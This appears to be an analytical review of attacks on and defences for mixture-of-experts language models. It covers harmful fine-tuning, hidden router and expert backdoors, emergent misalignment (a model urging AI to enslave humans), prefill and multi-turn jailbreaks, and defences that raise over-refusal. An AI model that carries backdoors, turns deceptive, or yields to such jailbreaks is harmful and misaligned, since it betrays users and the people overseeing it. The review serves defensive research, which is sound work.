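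A direct test would be to take a model that stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning and force it to route those requests as the original model does. If the model refused again, the change in routing would have been responsible. If it still complied, SafeMoE must work mainly by protecting something other than routing.

How well the defence works also seems to depend on who chooses which parts of the model to train. A similar penalty left most of the damage in place when *RASET* fine-tuned only a few selected experts. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the attacker supplied harmful data but did not pick particular experts. A routing penalty may therefore work well against a customer who can only upload examples and less well against someone who controls the training. In practice, someone who has the weights would train without the penalty.

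### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. They reported that, on prompts unrelated to code, the model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* tested for the same effect in GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B after fine-tuning them on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. Misalignment tended to spread less in sparser models, and the paper suggests sparsity as a way to contain it. One plausible reason is that narrow examples may mostly update the experts that process them, so a model with many inactive experts could keep more of its original behaviour elsewhere.

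Three models are too few to establish the pattern. Mixtral uses 25% of its experts for each token, GPT-OSS-20B 12.5% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 6.25%. Even if misalignment followed that order perfectly, this would happen by chance one time in six. The number of active parameters follows the same order, so computation per token could be the cause instead. Mixtral is also well over a year older than the other two and had different safety training. All three are mixture-of-experts models, so the correlation does not show how such models compare with dense ones.

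In Kim and colleagues' tests, sparsity gave little protection against fine-tuning on directly harmful examples, whatever its effect on how misalignment spreads. Llama 4 Scout uses one of its 16 routed experts for each token, the same proportion as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models answered most of the harmful requests after fine-tuning.

### Hidden triggers

The fine-tuning described so far changes how a model behaves for everyone, so an ordinary safety test can detect the damage. A backdoor is harder to find because it changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a hidden trigger, such as a rare word or a fixed phrase. If the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and a test set of a few hundred requests will almost certainly not include the right one.

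*BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who downloads an open-weight model, adds a backdoor and publishes the result as an improved version. The attacker has white-box access before publication but can only supply inputs afterwards. The victim is anyone who downloads the altered model and uses it in a product.

Their attack places the change mainly in experts that the model seldom uses for the task in question. In a dense model, a hidden change acts on every token and can disturb ordinary answers, whereas an altered expert directly affects only the tokens that the router sends to it. Wang and colleagues express this as a limit on the direct effect of the altered experts:

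change in the layer's output ≤ largest change in any altered expert's output × total weight of the altered experts

Suppose the altered experts' outputs have changed by at most 5 units. If ordinary text gives these experts a total weight of 0.02, the layer's output changes by at most 0.1. If the trigger raises their weight to 0.6, the limit rises to 3. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a high weight does not guarantee a large effect. It also leaves out indirect effects, which matter here because the attack changes attention as well as the experts.

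Wang and colleagues tested the backdoor on Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, with five target behaviours. Three were wrong labels for the sentiment, topic or emotion of a text. The others were a slanted tone and the refusal of requests that the model would normally answer. In most combinations of model and behaviour, the trigger worked more than 98% of the time, and the models did about as well as before on inputs without it. None of the five behaviours involves answering a harmful request, so the study's "attack success rate" measures something different from the one in safety tests. The results show that someone can hide a behaviour in these models, but not how well the method would hide a general willingness to help with crime.

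Seven general defences, designed for dense models, left the success rate above 80%. Removing the seldom-used experts disabled the backdoor but substantially reduced the model's performance on unrelated tasks. Load balancing helps to explain this loss, since an expert that is idle when the model sorts film reviews probably processes other kinds of text. Load balancing also makes the backdoor harder to conceal, because changes in the altered expert's output may be easier to notice on those other kinds of text.

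Fine-tuning only the routers can plant a backdoor in a mixture-of-experts model. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* did this to OLMoE and left its experts unchanged, so checking only the experts for tampering would not have revealed the backdoor. The model kept its accuracy on ordinary inputs but showed the target behaviour about 99.8% of the time when the trigger was present. Masking the expert that the trigger favoured in each layer lowered this rate, so the backdoor depended on sending triggered inputs to existing experts.

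Comparing the routers with those of the original model would reveal a change, but many models fine-tuned for legitimate purposes also have altered routers. An auditor would still have to work out why the change was made.

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) introduced BadSwitch, the attack that Wang and colleagues describe as closest to their own. They say it restricts triggered inputs to selected experts and requires the attacker to control routing while the model is in use. That is much more control than an attacker needs to publish altered weights. A dishonest hosting company might have it, as might someone who persuades users to install modified software along with the model. An attacker would not have it if the user ran the downloaded weights in standard software.

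Developers can also introduce a compromised expert themselves when they build a mixture by combining several fine-tuned language models, each of which becomes an expert. Kim, Na and colleagues, in *MOEVIL*, warn that a capable model from an untrusted source could make the whole system less safe. A developer who builds a mixture this way would therefore need to test the finished model as well as its parts.

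### Fine-tuning a model for harm before release

A high refusal rate offers limited reassurance to a developer about to publish a model's weights, because other people can fine-tune most of the refusals away. The developer therefore needs to estimate how much harm someone could do with the model after removing its refusals and training it further.

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, the family that includes GPT-OSS-20B, in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published on 5 August 2025, the day it released the models. The researchers used "malicious fine-tuning", which aims to make a model as capable as possible in a dangerous field. This goes further than removing refusals, because a willing model may still lack the skill to do much damage.

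For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. They then compared the fine-tuned models with other open-weight models and closed ones.

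The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the "High" capability level for both fields in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

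The result of OpenAI's worst-case study is best read as a minimum for what determined people could get out of gpt-oss. OpenAI had expert staff and knew its own model well, so few outsiders could have done better at the time. But copies of the weights remain available, and later users may have better training data and methods. The study also covers only two kinds of harm, leaving out others such as fraud and harassment, which need far less skill.

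The comparison is also out of date. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so o3 no longer represents the best closed models. Open-weight models have also grown. Mistral Large 4, whose weights came out in October 2026, has roughly nine times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss model. A larger model does not necessarily have more dangerous capabilities, but the 2025 result does not show that a newer model would stay below o3 after the same treatment, so each one needs its own test.

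Stronger open models also make one of OpenAI's two comparisons, the one with existing open models, easier to pass. Successive developers can each truthfully claim that their model barely advances what open models can already do, yet the total increase after several releases could be large. Comparing each fine-tuned model with a fixed level of capability, as OpenAI did indirectly through o3 and its "High" threshold, would make that increase visible.

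## Which defences suit this architecture?

The most promising defences so far retrain selected experts. Three methods from 2026 do this, and in their developers' tests each one sharply reduced harmful answers to some kinds of request, usually with a modest loss of general ability. The evidence is weaker than the headline figures make it look, because few of the tests used attacks designed to defeat the defence, and the main evaluations of two of the three methods did not measure over-refusal. None of the methods stops a person who has the weights and is willing to retrain the model.

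### A shortcut in ordinary safety training

The obvious response to jailbreaks is more safety training, in which developers collect disguised requests that the model answers and train all its parameters so that it refuses them. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that this training can succeed by routing jailbreaks to experts that already tend to refuse, without changing the experts that helped to answer them, which the paper calls an alignment shortcut. A differently worded request may then reach the unchanged experts again.

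The researchers tested the idea on OLMoE. They recorded which experts the original model used when it processed jailbreaks, forced the retrained model to process the same jailbreaks with those experts, and then lifted the restriction while it wrote its answer. If training had changed the right experts, the model should still have refused. The table gives attack success rates, with the researchers' own method, RASA, in the last two columns.

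| Jailbreak | Original model | All parameters retrained | Retrained, original routes | RASA | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack (scrambled characters) | 53% | 1% | 39% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 90% | 0% | 46% | 0% | 4% |
| Persuasion (persuasive rewriting) | 76% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 4% |

Restoring the original routes undid between half and three quarters of the improvement from ordinary retraining. This is good evidence that routing can affect refusal, because the model had taken these routes by itself, whereas *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* had to search for its routes.

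After ordinary retraining, however, jailbreaks still activated the experts that RASA identifies as responsible at more than 80% of the earlier rate. Avoiding those experts can explain the result only if a few routing choices matter far more than the rest.

According to the paper's figures, the retrained models also refused between 72% and 100% of XSTest's harmless requests, and the one trained on DeepInception solved only about 1% of school-level maths problems. RASA uses no general-purpose training examples. If these models had none either, training only on refusals may have produced the shortcut. Developers normally include harmless requests in safety training, so the experiment does not show that released models rely on this shortcut.

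### Repairing experts, then the router

RASA trains the experts and the router in separate phases so that rerouting cannot substitute for changing the experts.

It starts from pairs of requests, each made up of a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. Because the model changes during training, RASA checks the pairs again in each round and discards any that no longer behave this way. It then scores every expert:

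score = share of disguised requests that activate the expert − share of plain requests that activate it

An expert that is active on 60% of the disguised requests and 35% of the plain ones scores 0.25. RASA selects the experts with the highest scores. These are almost the reverse of the control experts in *SAFEX*, which are active on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreaks. Both studies call their experts "safety-critical", although *SAFEX* looks for experts that help produce refusals and RASA looks for experts that help produce harmful answers.

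In the first phase of training, the router and all other experts stay fixed while the selected experts learn to refuse the disguised requests:

expert loss = −Σ ln P(next token of the refusal)

If a refusal had two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss would be 0.693 + 0.223, or about 0.92. Training lowers the loss by making the refusal more likely. A separate language model writes refusals in varied wording so that the experts do not just memorise one phrase.

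In the second phase, the experts stay fixed and the router learns to treat disguised requests more like the plain ones that the model refuses:

router loss = average over layers of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the average routing weight of expert i for the plain requests, and qᵢ is the same average for the disguised ones. SafeMoE uses the same kind of divergence to keep routes steady during fine-tuning. Because the loss compares averages over a batch, it can be zero even if individual requests take different routes.

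RASA repeats the two phases for three rounds. The paper recommends selecting about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, but the selection changes from batch to batch. Across all batches, RASA selected between 234 and 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, mostly in the first four layers. It retrained at least 79% of the 256 experts in those layers, which is closer to rebuilding the layers than to repairing a few faulty experts.

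### How well the repair worked

The researchers tested RASA on 100 AdvBench requests held out of training, disguised with the same three jailbreak methods used in training. The last column of the table shows over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model | Defence | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | None | 53% | 90% | 76% | 17% |
| OLMoE | SteerMoE | 50% | 87% | 73% | 17% |
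| OLMoE | SafeMoE | 47% | 82% | 70% | 22% |
| OLMoE | RASA | 0% | 0% | 2% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 96% | 96% | 91% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | SteerMoE | 93% | 92% | 89% | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | SafeMoE | 88% | 92% | 87% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RASA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

RASA stopped almost all the attacks without lowering general ability much, but it made Qwen3-30B-A3B refuse almost five times as many harmless requests. On Mixtral, RASA reduced the attack success rate to at most 3%, with an over-refusal rate of about 19%. The comparison with SafeMoE is not quite fair, because SafeMoE was designed to preserve existing refusals during fine-tuning, not to add resistance to jailbreaks.

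The near-zero rates depend partly on the judge. Using the same criteria, GPT-4o-mini labelled 0% to 2% of the defended OLMoE's answers harmful, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 4% to 7%. The defence carried over reasonably well to new requests. On StrongREJECT, attacks using the same three kinds of disguise succeeded 1%, 3% and 13% of the time.

It carried over much less reliably to unseen jailbreak methods. The researchers trained each model on one method and tested it on the other two, which gave 12 comparisons. The attack success rate fell in six and rose in six. Some of the falls were large, such as from 90% to 42% on DeepInception after OLMoE had trained on persuasion, while no rise exceeded nine points. The paper describes consistent improvement on unseen methods, but these results do not support that.

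Jailbreaks spread over several messages were harder to stop. After training on such conversations, OLMoE still gave harmful answers in 32% of test conversations written by people, and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 24%. A version of RASA designed for conversations failed about half the time against X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan a conversation and adjust it as they go.

The choice of experts seems to matter more for side effects than for stopping a known jailbreak. When the researchers trained random experts in OLMoE instead, the model resisted each jailbreak used in training just as well, but its over-refusal rate rose by a further 22 to 72 points. They see this as more evidence of the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the layer sums its experts' outputs, so any large enough group of experts that have learned to refuse can outweigh the rest.

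Most of RASA's gain comes from the experts. Copying the repaired experts into the original OLMoE lowered its attack success rate from 90% to 26%. Training only the router left success rates of 82% on FlipAttack and 92% on DeepInception. Restoring the original versions of the selected experts in the defended model raised the rate from 0% to 69%, while restoring an equal number of random experts raised it to 8%. The random-expert control is weak because RASA had never changed most of those experts, so restoring them made no difference.

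The researchers also tested RASA with an attack adapted to it. With white-box access, they optimised text to produce harmful answers while avoiding the repaired experts. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary retraining and 12% with RASA. This is a harder test than a fixed set of prompts, but trying to avoid the repaired experts may have weakened the attack. Most experts in the early layers had been repaired, so few routes avoided them, and an attack that didn't try to avoid them might have succeeded more often. The test also covers only one model and one type of attack.

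### Spreading safety over more experts

If safety depends on a few experts, an attacker can remove it by disabling or bypassing them. *MESA* therefore trains additional experts to refuse and adjusts the router to use them for harmful requests.

It chooses the experts with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving something from where it is to where it is needed at the lowest total cost. The standard example is moving earth from several heaps into several holes. MESA moves routing weight between experts, and the *MESA* slides name the two aims it balances: keeping the cost of adapting the experts low and preserving the model's existing routing. For a single harmful request, the new weights πᵢ are those that minimise

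Σ πᵢCᵢ + ε Σ πᵢ ln(πᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the original weight of expert i, Cᵢ is the penalty for giving it safety work, and ε controls how much the original routing influences the result. The solution makes each new weight πᵢ proportional to pᵢ × exp(−Cᵢ ÷ ε). Suppose two experts have original weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and penalties of 1 and 0. With ε = 1, each gets a new weight of about 0.50. Raising ε to 10 keeps the weights close to their original values, at about 0.71 and 0.29.

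The cost depends on how busy an expert is, ranked from 0 for the busiest to 100 for the least busy:

cost = 1 ÷ [(rank + a) × (100 − rank)²]

*MESA* sets a to 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the method most favours experts at ranks of 20 and about 27, respectively. These experts are busy, but not the busiest. *MESA* argues that the busiest experts have little left to learn about safety, while idle ones are easily damaged and hard to bring into use. It supports this with a theorem in which the risk of damage grows without limit as an expert's use approaches zero. However, the theorem assumes that an expert's sensitivity to change rises faster than its use falls, which is most of what it is meant to prove.

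MESA trains the selected experts and the router on 15,000 safety examples and 15,000 general ones. The router learns the new weights for harmful requests and learns to keep the original ones for ordinary requests, because the cost there is zero. The table compares MESA with two methods that are not tailored to the architecture: ordinary fine-tuning on examples, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. WildJailbreak is a collection of jailbreak prompts, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite requests repeatedly.

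| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, PAIR | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | None added | 56.6% | 47.9% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.3% | 24.9% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | GRPO | 55.9% | 44.7% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MESA | 9.1% | 26.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None added | 24.7% | 33.2% | 96.7% |
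| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.0% | 12.8% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 5.6% | 8.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MESA | 2.4% | 9.3% | 96.4% |

MESA offers the best balance on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although PAIR succeeded on more than a quarter of requests. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO did about as well, so a method designed for mixture-of-experts models may not always be necessary. Small differences in the table mean little, because in a later comparison of settings *MESA* reports a WildJailbreak rate of 3.1% for what appears to be the same DeepSeek configuration that scored 9.1% here.

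To test whether safety had become less concentrated, the researchers masked random experts or the five or ten busiest on harmful requests. In most cases, MESA stayed safer than both the original model and a defence from *SAFEX* that strengthens the experts *SAFEX* identifies. This supports MESA's main claim, but the test was mild compared with the most effective masking attack in an earlier section, which disabled about a fifth of all experts on average. A harder test would mask more experts and rank them again after MESA's training, because that training moves safety work away from the experts that were originally busiest.

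The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite with the harmful-route search from *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*. The attack succeeded 0% of the time against MESA, 15.38% against the *SAFEX* defence and 22.73% against GRPO. But it also had a 0% success rate against ordinary fine-tuning, so resisting this attack does not require spreading safety over more experts. The tests may also have used few requests. Neither non-zero rate is possible with JailbreakBench's full 100 requests, and the smallest totals that could produce them are 13 and 22. A defence with a true failure rate of 10% would show no failures in about a quarter of 13-request tests.

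The result for ordinary fine-tuning is also hard to reconcile with the alignment shortcut. If fine-tuning had left harmful routes in place, a search over routes should have found some of them. But the two studies used different models, and half of *MESA*'s training examples were general ones, which may have prevented the shortcut. *MESA* also tested plain requests, whereas the RASA study restored the routes that jailbreaks had taken.

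### Placing safety in the shared experts

Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, put the extra safety training into the shared experts, which process every token whatever the router decides. They leave the model's existing parameters unchanged and add a small trainable correction to each matrix W in these experts:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are narrow matrices, so the additions amount to no more than 0.25% of the model's size. SEAL trains them by direct preference optimisation on 41,251 pairs of safe and unsafe replies. For each pair, the loss is

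−ln σ(0.1 × [ln(s′ ÷ s) − ln(u′ ÷ u)])

where s and s′ are the probabilities of the safe reply before and after the change, and u and u′ are those of the unsafe reply. At the start, nothing has changed and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe reply and halves that of the unsafe one, the loss falls to 0.63. A variant called SEAL++ also discourages changes to neurons that already respond strongly to harmful prompts.

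The architecture guarantees that the shared experts run on every token, but not that the model refuses. A shared expert's contribution may be too weak to outweigh the routed experts and attention, and its output can change if different routes in earlier layers alter its input. The guarantee also does not prevent someone from editing the shared expert itself.

The table shows attack success rates before and after SEAL. In the last column, the attacker silenced safety-related neurons in the routed experts and then sent plain requests.

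| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Routed neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% | 39.4% → 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% | 74.2% → 13.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% | 48.0% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% | 5.9% → 13.2% |

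SEAL worked best on plain requests, and jailbreaks still succeeded 24% to 58% of the time. The large improvement in DeepSeek-MoE-16B is hard to judge without a measure of over-refusal, because training that favours safe replies may also make a model refuse harmless requests.

The guarantee was not enough for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. When its routed neurons were silenced, the model gave more than twice as many harmful answers with SEAL as without it, even though its shared experts ran on every token. The shared expert in each layer has only 512 neurons, compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE. Meng and colleagues think that most of this model's safety is in its routed experts, and that training the shared experts may have disturbed the routing or activity that this safety relied on.

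They also compared training shared experts with training routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE. Training the shared experts with SEAL++ lowered the attack success rate on plain requests from 27.5% to 13.1%. Training three routed experts with about as many added parameters lowered it only to 22.2%, and training both kinds lowered it to 8.2%. When an attacker silenced neurons in both kinds of expert, attacks on the model with both kinds trained succeeded 4.8% of the time. The paper's summary attributes this figure to combining SEAL with a router-level defence, but the experiment trained routed experts, not the router. But jailbreaks succeeded more often after training both kinds (61.8%) than after SEAL++ alone (56.5%).

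### Many experts or one that always runs

MESA and SEAL protect against different failures. MESA spreads safety over many experts, so an attacker who disables a few of them should not be able to remove it, but the router still has to send harmful requests to enough of the rest. SEAL avoids that dependence on the router by putting the added safety in the shared experts. A model often has only one or two of these per layer, which makes them an easy target for someone with the weights. Models without shared experts, such as Mixtral, cannot use SEAL.

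Shared experts have been harder to attack in practice than this suggests. When Meng and colleagues silenced safety-related neurons in the shared experts of four models with SEAL, the attack success rate on plain requests rose from 8.5% to 21.1% in DeepSeek-MoE-16B and by about four percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, but barely changed in the other two. Silencing selected neurons is a limited attack, though, and someone able to do that could also remove SEAL's additions entirely.

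For ordinary jailbreaks, the choice of training examples may matter more than the choice of which experts to train. RASA used training examples of the same kinds of jailbreak as its main test, and it stopped nearly all of the attacks in that test. SEAL used a general collection of safe and unsafe replies and stopped far fewer attacks. This difference could arise even if both methods had trained the same experts, so the results do not show that repairing routed experts works better than strengthening shared ones. To compare the two approaches, researchers would need to use the same examples for both methods, on a model that has both kinds of expert.

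### Control while the model runs

SteerMoE, which Fayyaz and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires no retraining. According to *MASCing* (2026), SteerMoE compares how often each expert is active on two contrasting sets of prompts, then overrides the router's scores for selected experts while the model runs. Setting an expert's score to plus infinity makes the router always pick it, and setting the score to minus infinity prevents the router from picking it.

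An operator can turn this control on or off without changing any weights. In the tests of RASA, it had almost no effect on over-refusal or general ability, but it lowered attack success by only two to four points. Other settings might work better.

The same control can make a model less safe. An operator who excludes experts that support refusal is performing a type of masking attack described earlier, and Meng and colleagues list expert steering as both an attack and a defence.

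### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence can look strong because it was tested only against attacks designed for undefended models. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. The table shows the extent to which the evaluations used adaptive attacks, along with the side effects they measured.

| Method | Models | Attacks | Over-refusal | Change in general ability | Attack adapted to the defence |
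|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASA | OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Mixtral | Three kinds of jailbreak, plus conversations | Up 7 points in OLMoE and 19 in Qwen3 | Small | Text that avoids repaired experts, on OLMoE only |
| MESA | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Jailbreaks, masking, search for harmful routes | Not in the main tests | Qwen3 lost 6.2 points in coding and 4.6 in science | None in the main tests |
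| SEAL | Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Plain requests, jailbreaks, fine-tuning, silenced neurons | Not in the main tests | Average loss below one point | Silencing neurons only in the unprotected routed experts |
| SteerMoE, as tested for RASA | OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Three kinds of jailbreak | Up by at most 1 point | None measurable | None |

Meng and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who knows which experts SEAL protects and targets the others, but they acknowledge that they did not test one who exploits how the defence identifies safety neurons. In their test on 50 requests, the automated attack GCG raised the attack success rate from 28% to 40% without a defence and from 6% to 14% with SEAL++, but left it at 8% with SEAL. The change for SEAL++ is only four requests. GCG also did poorly against several mixture-of-experts models discussed in an earlier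 section, so resisting it is limited evidence of robustness.

### When the user holds the weights

These defences protect a model only while people use it as supplied. If a developer adds one to a model that is already public, anyone can keep using the original. Adding the defence before the first release avoids this problem, but users can still edit or fine-tune the model.

SEAL's fine-tuning test shows how little training it takes to weaken a defended model. After three passes through 300 harmful examples, the defended models answered 47% to 87% of harmful requests, compared with 53% to 94% for the undefended ones. The defence reduced the damage but left every model badly weakened. A determined user could also train for longer, or choose which experts to train, as *RASET* did.

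Meng and colleagues argue that SEAL++ at least makes attacks harder, and estimate that silencing neurons in DeepSeek-MoE-16B takes 4.3 or more times as much effort with the defence. This figure is the ratio of the attack success rates without the defence (73.7%) and with it (17.3%), for the same amount of silencing. It does not measure how many more neurons an attacker would have to silence to reach 73.7% again. Doing so might take only slightly more neurons, or it might be impossible without ruining the model.

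The defences may still help honest users, who may weaken a model's refusals by accident when they compress it or fine-tune it for harmless work. A model that starts with a larger safety margin could lose some of that margin without becoming dangerous.

### What filters add on a hosted service

A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can also filter requests and answers. An answer filter suits mixture-of-experts models because it checks the text regardless of which experts produced it. If a jailbreak triggers a poorly trained route, the harmful answer still has to get past the filter.

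Some input filters measure perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Perplexity is calculated from the probability that the model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and at 0.001 it is 1,000. Text optimised by an automated attack often looks like gibberish and has high perplexity, so a provider can block it. An attack written as a fluent story or a persuasive argument has low perplexity and gets through.

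The benefit of a filter depends on how well it catches the harmful answers that the model fails to refuse. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 jailbreaks. A filter that catches 80% of those answers lets four through. If it catches 80% of plainly harmful text but only half of the answers that jailbreaks produce, it lets ten through. Such a gap is realistic. RASA did not use Llama Guard 3 as its second judge because earlier work had reported that it missed many successful jailbreaks, and providers can use the same kind of classifier as a filter. Filters also block some harmless requests, which adds to the model's own over-refusal.

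Meng and colleagues expect SEAL to work alongside input filters, since it changes only the model's parameters, but they have not tested the combination. Adding their separate results together would not show how well they work in combination, because SEAL and the filter may fail on the same requests. A useful test would send adaptive jailbreaks to the complete service and count the harmful answers that reach the user.

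## What have safety tests of released models found?

Several leading open-weight mixture-of-experts models refuse almost every plainly worded request for help with weapons or terrorism, but comply with most such requests when a tester uses a simple jailbreak. Some also carry out offensive hacking tasks without a jailbreak. The tests do not show that the mixture-of-experts design causes these weaknesses. Closed models often fail under attack too, and some mixture-of-experts models have scored close to a leading closed one.

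### FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in November. DeepSeek has used mixtures of experts for its main models since 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). FAR.AI does not sell models, but it ranks developers' safeguards and promotes a minimum standard for them.

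For the first test, reported in *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) used DeepSeek's official API to request help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but three attacks each succeeded almost every time.

| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Text the attacker controls | Attacker's time | Success rate |
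|---|---|---|---|
| Reused public jailbreak | User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | User's message and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Pre-written start of the reply | User's message, system prompt and start of the reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

None of these attacks requires the model's weights. Users of a chat website normally cannot write the system prompt or the start of the reply, but DeepSeek's API lets customers write both. The attack that needed the least access also worked best. It was a jailbreak that someone had written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked unchanged on the new model, despite any safety training DeepSeek had added since.

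Struppek and colleagues do not report how many requests they tested or which judge they used. If 99.6% is a simple share of answers, there were at least 223 answers, because one failure among fewer would round to a lower figure. A sample that large is enough to show that the attacks usually work. A poor judge could inflate the rate, but even if a fifth of the answers it counted as harmful were harmless, the true rate would still be about 80%.

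Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (November 2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they wrote the start of its answer for it, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. They used the same short text every time, so an attacker who has that text can reuse it for other requests without further work.

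### Why direct requests give such different results

Harmful requests are easiest to recognise when they are plainly worded, and safety training includes many requests of this kind. A jailbreak tests whether the model still refuses when a prompt pressures it to comply.

The attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how the same learned behaviour can produce both very low and very high rates of harmful answers. A language model picks each token based on all the text so far, including its own reply. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99.7% of the time, but finishes a harmful answer 99% of the time once the reply has started to comply. It will answer about 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but 99% when someone else has written a compliant opening to the reply. More training on refusing direct requests could reduce the 0.3% to zero and leave the 99% unchanged. To lower the 99%, developers would have to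 train the model on replies that start to comply and then stop.

This explanation does not involve the router. Kaya got harmful continuations from small dense models in the same way, by forcing the first words of their replies.

Anthropic reported a similar gap for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu). GLM-5.3-Flash, the mixture of experts with 288 routed experts described earlier, is a lighter variant of this model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 refused direct requests about as often as Anthropic's models, but a deceptive role-playing prompt succeeded 64% of the time and pre-writing part of the model's reasoning succeeded 92%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and is campaigning for AI regulation, so it has reasons to publicise such a result. But the finding resembles FAR.AI's,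 and other researchers can check it because the weights are public.

Closed models show a gap too, especially when the attacker uses a conversation. Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks across more than 1,400 conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attack success rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. The rate rose from low single digits to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from similarly low rates to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models. It fell for Amazon's Nova models. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single prompts but the lowest of any model in conversations, at about 8%.

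Some of the rise comes from attackers having more chances. Cisco's totals average about five attacks per conversation. For Gemini, if each attack had an independent 18% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 63% of conversations (1 − 0.82⁵), which accounts for most of the increase. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives about 13%, roughly half the observed rate. Rewording requests and building context over several messages probably account for much of the rest.

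### Success per attempt and success per attack

Some published rates are far lower than FAR.AI's because they measure something else. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, pays members of the public to try to break models. In a November 2026 contest, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

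Nemotron's rate of 11.4% does not show that it is safer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because Gray Swan counts the failed attempts people make while looking for an attack that works, whereas FAR.AI reports how often a finished attack succeeds. If someone tries 100 wordings and finds one that works on every request, the success rate per attempt is 1%, but the attack they found works 100% of the time. Gray Swan's contest is more informative about how hard it is to find a working attack. About three quarters of its participants never broke any model.

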